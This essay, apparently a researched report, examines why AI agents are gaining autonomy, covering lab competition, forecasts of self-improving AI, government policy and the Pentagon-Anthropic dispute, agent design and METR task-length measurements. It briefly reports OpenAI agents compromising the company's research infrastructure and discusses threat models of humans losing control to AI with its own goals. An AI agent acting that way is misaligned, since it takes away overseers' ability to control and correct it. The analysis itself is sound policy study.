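This demand would exist without a race, because a laboratory with no rivals would also want faster and cheaper research. OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher to lower the cost of AI, work on safety and build defenses against dangerous systems, none of which depends on having a competitor. Competition adds a reason to hand over the work early, before the agents are reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

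### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz read the same filing closely and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means no longer leaving AI research to humans, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

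The phrase "closing the loop" is Anthropic's, but in the June essay it referred to a stage that might never arrive. Calling it the core business plan is Mowshowitz's interpretation. The cover of Anthropic's filing describes the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Prospectuses also list whatever might hurt a business, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning about falling behind is weaker evidence of strategy than a budget or an internal plan.

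The same cover page identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors therefore can't say that the law leaves them no choice but to put profit first.

### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the size of the prize

How urgent the race is depends on how much the winner stands to gain, and researchers disagree about that. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and data, each improvement helps them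 find the next, and ten years of progress might take six months.

Erdil put the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, much earlier than he once expected. In 2025 he and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence was three decades away.

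These forecasts can change which game a laboratory thinks it is playing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rushing alone is worth 2 points, plus another 4 if the feedback loop takes off. If the chance of that is 20%, Erdil's upper figure, rushing alone is worth 2.8 points on average, less than the 3 for waiting together, so the laboratory is in an assurance game. If the chance is 50%, rushing alone is worth 4, and the laboratory is in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects a runaway loop would therefore find it harder to trust an agreement, and that belief is enough to cause the race even if Erdil turns out to be right.

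This calculation treats the runaway loop as a gain for the winner, which assumes that the winner could control what it had built. But Kokotajlo expects that people will probably lose control to AI systems with goals of their own unless something substantially slows the companies down. If he is right, the extra 4 points should be a large loss, and a self-interested laboratory would wait even if its rivals rushed, unless it thought it would handle the danger better than they would.

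Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives another reason to doubt the value of a lead. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argued that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the laboratory would then be unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. A lead is worth less to a laboratory if a rival can copy it. Christiano also thought that no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

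Other researchers expect the loop to get stuck on deciding what to research. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of another of Patel's discussions, reports that three AI researchers found it credible that AI would make people in their field ten times more productive within two years. But one of them, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, said a self-driving loop would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose a new goal without going off course. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which provides a platform for training models, pointed to the origins of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict text instead. O'Neill attributed this choice to human intuition rather than optimization toward a known target, and nobody knows whether AI can make such leaps.

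If they are right, agents could greatly speed up research while people chose its direction. Laboratories would still want agents that run experiments for days without help, but would gain less from removing the researchers who decide which experiments to run.

### A trap or an excuse

Critics object that the people who say they have no choice helped create the race. The founders of OpenAI started the laboratory in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Each new laboratory added to the competitive pressure on the others.

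Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Their alarm is evidence that people inside the companies see a race, but not that any one company could end it by stopping. Companies can create a race and still be unable to escape it, although having created it gives them a stronger duty to help everyone get out.

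One way to test whether competition forces laboratories to keep pace is to look at what happens when they slow down. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Mowshowitz reports that it was Anthropic, which hadn't announced a comparable pause, that struggled that quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months. A laboratory can apparently stop for two weeks, or fall behind for a quarter, without disaster. Neither case shows what would happen if a delay let a rival get a whole generation ahead.

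OpenAI's records also show that a partial slowdown may barely slow a laboratory. On August 7 the company put tighter restrictions on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers found other uses for the machines. The amount used on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

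A laboratory's response to binding rules is another test of whether competition forces it to rush. If so, it should welcome a limit that applies equally to its rivals, since the limit would remove its reason for doing so. OpenAI wants the law to require companies, itself included, to report publicly on their progress toward self-improving AI. Such reports would help in an assurance game by showing each laboratory what the others were doing, but they would do little in a prisoner's dilemma because they impose no penalty for rushing. Records of how companies lobby on bills that would limit them would be better evidence than their general support for regulation.

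It would also help to know what laboratories do with a lead. If a company is six months ahead and spends none of that time on extra safety work, its rivals are a poor explanation for its haste. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. But in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Internal documents could show whether managers who overruled requests for more testing were worried about a particular rival's release or about missing a sales target.

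The research race can explain only some kinds of autonomy. OpenAI could build an agent that runs experiments overnight to get ahead in that race, but the race gives it no obvious reason to build one that tracks the price of televisions for a shopper. If laboratories remove human approval steps as quickly in shopping and email as in research, they are probably competing for customers' money as well as to build the next model.

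## Governments as promoters, buyers and rivals

Governments have their own reasons to want AI agents, including economic growth, cheaper administration and military strength. They can set targets for adoption, buy agents for their staff, write standards that make agents easier to sell, and urge companies to hurry before another country gets ahead. If governments did these things before companies had agents on sale, companies may only have supplied what states asked for; otherwise, governments mostly added money and urgency.

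### China's 70% target

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

These numbers are easier to reach than they look. The target doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, firms or machines, and it groups agents with devices, which include AI-equipped phones and computers. If 75% of adults owned such a phone and 15% used an agent, an official who counted anyone with either could already report the target as met.

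To pursue the target, officials can use public spending and procurement, direct state-owned investment toward AI, and set up national centers where companies try out applications. The State Council also wants companies to offer "Agent as a Service", or renting out agents online, and wants officials to make allowances for failed experiments. Separate plans cover individual sectors. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

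The State Council gives much more attention to how widely people should use agents than to how independently the agents should act. A company could help meet the 2030 target with agents that ask permission before every purchase. The council wants agents used in software, finance, law, transport and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also calls repeatedly for "human-computer coordination" and tells officials to guide innovation toward areas likely to create jobs. As written, this policy is fairly close to what Acemoglu recommends.

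### Washington's plan and Albania's minister

The United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month before China's. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes the plan's purpose as helping the country achieve global dominance in AI. The plan concentrated on removing regulations, speeding up data center construction and exporting American AI, and it set no adoption target like China's. The main later steps on agents are a military strategy and a program of technical standards, both from early 2026.

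Civilian agencies have mostly bought what companies were already selling. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, agreed to make Anthropic's Claude available to all three branches, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The price was a nominal $1, too little to create much of a market. Anthropic presumably accepted it to win over officials who might pay more later.

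The court order also says that when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, it refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. This differs from commissioning an agent, because the agency had bought a general product and then needed an exception to its limits.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI assistant on the government's public-services website, would be the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised tenders free of corruption. The government had built Diella with Microsoft, using an OpenAI model, and didn't explain at the time how people would oversee its decisions.

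Rama wants autonomy for an unusual reason. Gwern argues that a person in the loop is too slow, but the worry in Albania is that the person may take bribes. Software would remove that risk, although whoever writes the criteria it applies could still be bribed.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Military demand for agents is more explicit. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", three of which directly concern autonomy.

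- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes these as tactics for fighting with and against autonomous drone swarms.
- **Agent Network** develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.
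- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build agents quickly and securely for the department's office work.

Hegseth also put pressure on units that might resist these changes. Officials will review the funding of military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. New models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat a seller's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion when buying models.

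The Pentagon's slogan, "Speed wins", covers both how quickly the department adopts new software and how fast a weapon acts in combat. Most of the strategy concerns adoption. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promises measures of "deployment velocity" for every project. A military could adopt a new model within a month and still have an officer approve each attack. The case against human approval comes from the speed of weapons in combat.

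### Ten seconds per drone

Suppose 100 drones attack a base over two minutes, and an officer needs 10 seconds to check each one before the defenses fire. One officer can check 12 drones in that time, so the base needs nine officers for 100 drones and 84 for 1,000. Drones are cheaper than trained officers, so the attacker can send more than the defenders can check. This is Gwern's bottleneck, with an opponent trying to make it worse. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs the operator's approval then can't act.

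However fast a swarm can act, the officer who launches it has to know where it will go, what it will attack and when it will stop, because friendly troops and civilians may be nearby. A thousand drones running the same model might also misidentify the same truck at the same moment, which fifty human operators would rarely do. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one drone can use it against all the others.

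If no officer chose the target of a wrongful killing, investigators may also find it hard to say whose decision to examine. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over the use of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

Militaries already partly solve this problem by approving limits on when a weapon may fire instead of approving each shot. Since about 1980, sailors have been able to set a warship's last-ditch defensive gun to fire at incoming missiles automatically. This works reasonably well because few other things at sea look like an incoming missile. Letting a weapon fire automatically in a city would be far more dangerous, because a delivery van may look much like a military one.

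The argument from speed is therefore strongest for defense against fast weapons and much weaker for choosing targets hours ahead. It hardly applies to planning a campaign and doesn't apply to office work, yet Hegseth's strategy calls for agents in all of these areas. Without estimating either risk, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI does what people intend).

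The armed forces' actions so far look more cautious. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said humans made the final decisions. This is the military's own account, and it omits how long those humans had to decide.

Office agents have also arrived slowly. GenAI.mil is the department's platform for giving its three million personnel access to commercial AI models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said in September 2026 that the platform offered no way to build agents or connect AI to an inbox. The official said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. Access may vary, since the platform's staff had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. But the Pentagon was clearly slower than its own employees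 to adopt agents. *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) counts Hegseth's strategy as the department's third in four years for accelerating AI, which suggests that such strategies don't always have much effect.

### Standards that help agents sell

A company that wants its agent to shop on another company's website needs the two systems to work together. The website's owner needs to know whose agent it is and whether to trust it. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, began a program on such problems. The aim is to ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence", according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

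The program has three parts, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST will support industry-led standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies. It will encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate. It will also fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity.

Companies that make agents or want to use them benefit most obviously. NIST also announced listening sessions on what prevents organizations from adopting AI. An official who asks about this will hear mostly from people who want to adopt it. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early because they might help shape standards before these influenced government purchasing and supervision. It listed three deadlines for comments and submissions between March 9 and April 2, 2026. A bank with lawyers who follow such notices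 could easily meet these deadlines, but a tenants' group probably wouldn't hear of them in time.

Other people could still benefit from the results. If every agent carried a reliable identity, someone who received a false bill from one could find out who was responsible. Secure agents are also harder for criminals to hijack. But this program covers how to make agents safe and compatible, and does not address whether a given job should be done by an agent.

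NIST was responding to products that already existed. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (CDO Magazine, 2026) includes a statement that agents "can now work autonomously for hours" and already write code, manage email and shop. Standards may help these products spread faster, but they came too late to explain why companies built them.

### "China will do it"

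The rivalry argument is that if the United States restrains its agents, China will build them anyway and gain the advantage. Hegseth's strategy never names China but refers to "adversaries", an "AI arms race" and a contest that will last for the foreseeable future. The argument turns Dafoe's mechanism into policy and, like his theory, applies only to technologies that actually decide who wins.

The argument can support very different policies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) began a public refusal of the Pentagon's demands by affirming that democracies must use AI to defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he supported strict limits on AI chip exports. So a person can believe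 firmly in the rivalry and still want a human to approve each attack.

Stanford University's AI Index counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion in Chinese AI. These figures exaggerate the difference in total spending because they leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, including large public investment funds. The United States also leads in computing power, but by a smaller margin. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity it could identify and China had 15%. The survey covered only part of the world's machines, and Chinese companies also rent computing abroad.

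A lead of this size weakens the claim that American laboratories can't risk a short delay. If China has a fifth of the computing power, it will usually take longer to train a comparable model, although better methods, stolen secrets or training on American models' answers could close some of the gap. People who cite the race seldom mention that the leader can be more cautious than a follower.

The compute gap matters much less for drones. A drone can run a small model on a cheap chip, and Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones. A country well behind in training the largest models could still build large swarms, so rivalry is a stronger argument for building defenses against drones than for rushing the next language model.

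AI Plus is also weak evidence that China intends to remove people from decisions. It is a civilian plan to spread AI through factories, farms, schools and shops, and it calls for systems that are safe and controllable. China's armed forces plan separately, and much of that planning is secret, so it isn't clear from public sources how far they will go in removing people from decisions. Each government can also use the other's statements to justify haste. Chinese officers who want more autonomous weapons can now quote Hegseth's memo, much as Szilard and Einstein pointed to German interest in uranium.

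### Anthropic's two exceptions

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should set the limits on how an AI system is used. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

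Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret clearance with those terms in place. In fall 2025, however, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

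Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, was that today's models weren't reliable enough for them. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defense. He said the Pentagon had declined his offer to work together on improving reliability.

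On surveillance, Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. No agency has enough staff to profile every citizen from those records, but AI could do it automatically. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the law was written when such profiling was impractical.

The Pentagon thought a supplier should not make such decisions. Common Dreams quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who dismissed the media's account of the dispute as fake and described the request as "simple, commonsense". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, develops the case further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that the military can't plan around a critical product if its maker keeps control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument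 for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. Anthropic was asking for a written promise it couldn't check. The promise would still have mattered, because an officer who broke it would have breached a contract.

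### From ultimatum to appeal

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as dangerous in one case and essential in the other.

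Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. But the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

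Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had used two different laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but not that it could punish a company it had rejected.

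The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work.

The two judges were partly concerned with different points in time. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it trains the next version, and Hegseth wants each new version within 30 days. A military that updates this often has to keep trusting whoever trains the model. It would depend on any supplier in this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

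On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. If both decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defense work, but the government can't use its broader measures to punish the company.

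Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the department was about 90% done replacing Claude. He said users of Maven, a military data system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because other developers were ready to sell. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly in the months after the ban. The Pentagon had demanded the right to choose the level of autonomy itself. The dispute doesn't show that it had a fully autonomous weapon ready to use Claude, and Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had never held up the military's use of his company's models.

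### Which came first

Operator, Claude Code and Codex were already on the market when the two governments published their plans in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI had listed agents among its five stages a year earlier. The Pentagon's strategy and NIST's program followed in 2026. Hegseth attributed the military race to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and planned to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment.

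Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue and less than 0.2% of its annualized revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is unlikely to have redesigned its products for a customer of that size.

Governments have a better claim to have started the shift if it is traced back to the 1980s. The Strategic Computing Initiative of that decade included projects to build a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding a software assistant that would learn to organize an officer's work. Researchers from that project later created Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Public money sustained work on agents through decades when, as Karpf describes, companies couldn't make them profitable. But the agents of 2025 were built on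 language models that private companies had trained mostly for private customers.

So far, governments have only modestly amplified this commercial shift. Their influence could be much greater in weapons such as armed swarms, which ordinary businesses don't buy. In that market, companies will develop as much autonomy as defense ministries are willing to pay for.

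## Does autonomy come with capability, or is it built in?

If autonomy appears on its own as models improve, the motives of companies, investors and governments matter less. Tracing how an agent is built, step by step, shows which parts of its autonomy someone had to add deliberately.

### Learning from text

A laboratory first trains a model on trillions of tokens of text to predict each next token. The laboratory doesn't need to be aiming for an agent, and the resulting model only continues the text it receives. But people's writing is full of plans, instructions and accounts of how somebody repaired a computer, so a model that predicts it well learns a good deal about how to do a job. The laboratory could leave out program code and technical forums, but the model would then also give worse advice about computers.

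Outsiders noticed that these models could act. OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run on its own.

### Learning to follow instructions

A raw text predictor may respond to a question with five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. To make GPT-3 more useful, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model on their preferences. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to the original's, even when that model was more than 100 times smaller.

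Developers write the guidelines for such contractors, so they influence how a model handles unclear requests. If someone asks for a party invitation but doesn't give a time, the model can ask for one, leave a blank or make one up. Training can encourage any of these habits. The choice matters little in a chatbot, but an agent that guesses wrong can end up buying the wrong thing.

### A loop and some tools

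A model produces only text, so a programmer has to write software that turns the text into actions. The basic version is short:

1. Send the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything so far.
2. If the reply contains a command, run it.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Repeat until the model reports that it has finished, or until it reaches a limit on time or money.

Researchers at Princeton University and Google published an influential version, ReAct, in October 2022. Their model alternated between writing out its reasoning and using a tool, such as a Wikipedia search. After seeing only one or two worked examples, it completed purchases in a simulated online shop at a rate 10 percentage points higher than systems trained specifically for shopping.

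AutoGPT brought the idea to a much larger audience. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Users typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 divide it into smaller tasks and work through them. It often repeated itself, lost track of the goal and ran up bills. By default, AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" turned this off. Both modes used the same model and tools, and differed only in whether the program waited for a person before running each command.

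A lab that sells access to a model can forbid customers to use it as an autonomous agent and cut off those who do. It has much less control if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

### Practice in simulated workplaces

A loop lets a model keep working, but it doesn't teach the model to work well for hours. Developers now train this ability with reinforcement learning, in practice settings called environments. An environment might contain a copy of a shop's website with invented customers, a task such as refunding one order and returning the item to stock, and a program that checks whether the shop's records are correct afterward.

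Companies now sell these environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, more than a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue. One seller is Mechanize, whose founders argue that full automation is inevitable. TechCrunch reported that it was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments.

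This spending shows that agents need deliberate work, but that work may not all be for autonomy. Training a model to fix bugs, for example, also makes it better at explaining them. A model that only gives advice would benefit much less from practice at clicking through the checkout of an imitation shop, so a laboratory that buys such environments is probably trying to build an agent.

Environment designers also influence how often an agent asks for help. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct result and nothing for a wrong one. It has a 70% chance of guessing what the customer meant, and a question would raise this to 95%. If the designer deducts c points for each question, asking is better when

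0.95 − c > 0.70

or when c is below 0.25. At a cost of 0.1 the agent should learn to ask, and at 0.3 it should learn to guess. If the designer also deducts 3 points for a wrong result, asking is worth up to 1 point. If the environment contains nobody who can answer, a question can't help and the agent learns not to bother. An equally capable model could therefore become a cautious agent or a presumptuous one.

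Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use for choosing a new research direction.

### Memory, accounts and default settings

The remaining steps are mostly ordinary product design. Engineers give an agent memory by saving notes from one session and adding them to the model's input in the next. They let it use an account by connecting it to the customer's email or storing a password, though they could instead provide read-only access or a separate account with a small spending limit. A more capable model might make better use of a bank account, but someone still has to give it access.

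In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) attribute part of the boom in agents to these additions and to letting models use more computation to reason before they answer. They also compare agents with self-driving cars, which designers have generally made cautious because the software can't fully understand what people on the road are doing. How readily a self-driving car gives way is therefore a choice its designers make, even though they intend it to drive itself.

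Default permissions determine what an agent may do before its user changes any settings. Anthropic's Claude Code normally needs approval before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something. Programmers can run the same model without these approvals by starting Claude Code with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic chose the default and the option's discouraging name, but the programmer or an employer decides whether to use the option.

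### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known evidence that autonomy comes with capability is a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which shows models completing longer and longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

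P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human experts start without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. A colleague who knows the project might finish sooner.

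The first five estimates below come from a summary by the newsletter Understanding AI. The last comes from a November 2026 METR update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported.

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
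| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

According to Faisal, the length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR had warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the update added much longer tasks. METR's title for the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

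Statisticians and hobbyists have checked the method and found the trend more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

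Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Much of the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was therefore easier than it looks, and the later jump to 12 hours was harder.

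### Half the time is not often enough

A model that succeeds half the time can be useful to someone who checks its work, but few people would let it act unsupervised. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success, but only 1.5 hours for 80%. The 12-hour figure had an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours.

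These two points give b a value of two thirds in the formula above. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be

12 hours / 99^1.5 ≈ 44 seconds

This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the illustration shows how a model could do impressive work on day-long projects and still not be ready to run unsupervised on jobs where errors have serious consequences.

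Real work also appears to be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, not from a METR measurement. Some of the failures inside OpenAI may also have been on tasks that nobody could have completed as written. Even so, measurement error alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

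### Does skill at long tasks follow general skill?

Autonomy has clearly increased along with capability over several years. The models that write better essays and solve harder equations also complete longer software tasks, and no laboratory has released a model that excels at everything except multi-step tasks.

The link between general capability and autonomy is less consistent among models from the same period. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model in general, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 had one of about 90 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 80, according to figures in the forum thread *tdko's shortform*. The difference is smaller among newer models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on a general index from the research group Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.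 Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering.

Results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents did far better at checking on training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, than at complex coding. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This unevenness suggests that general intelligence doesn't automatically make a model good at independent work. Models seem to do best at work that developers can give them as practice and check by machine.

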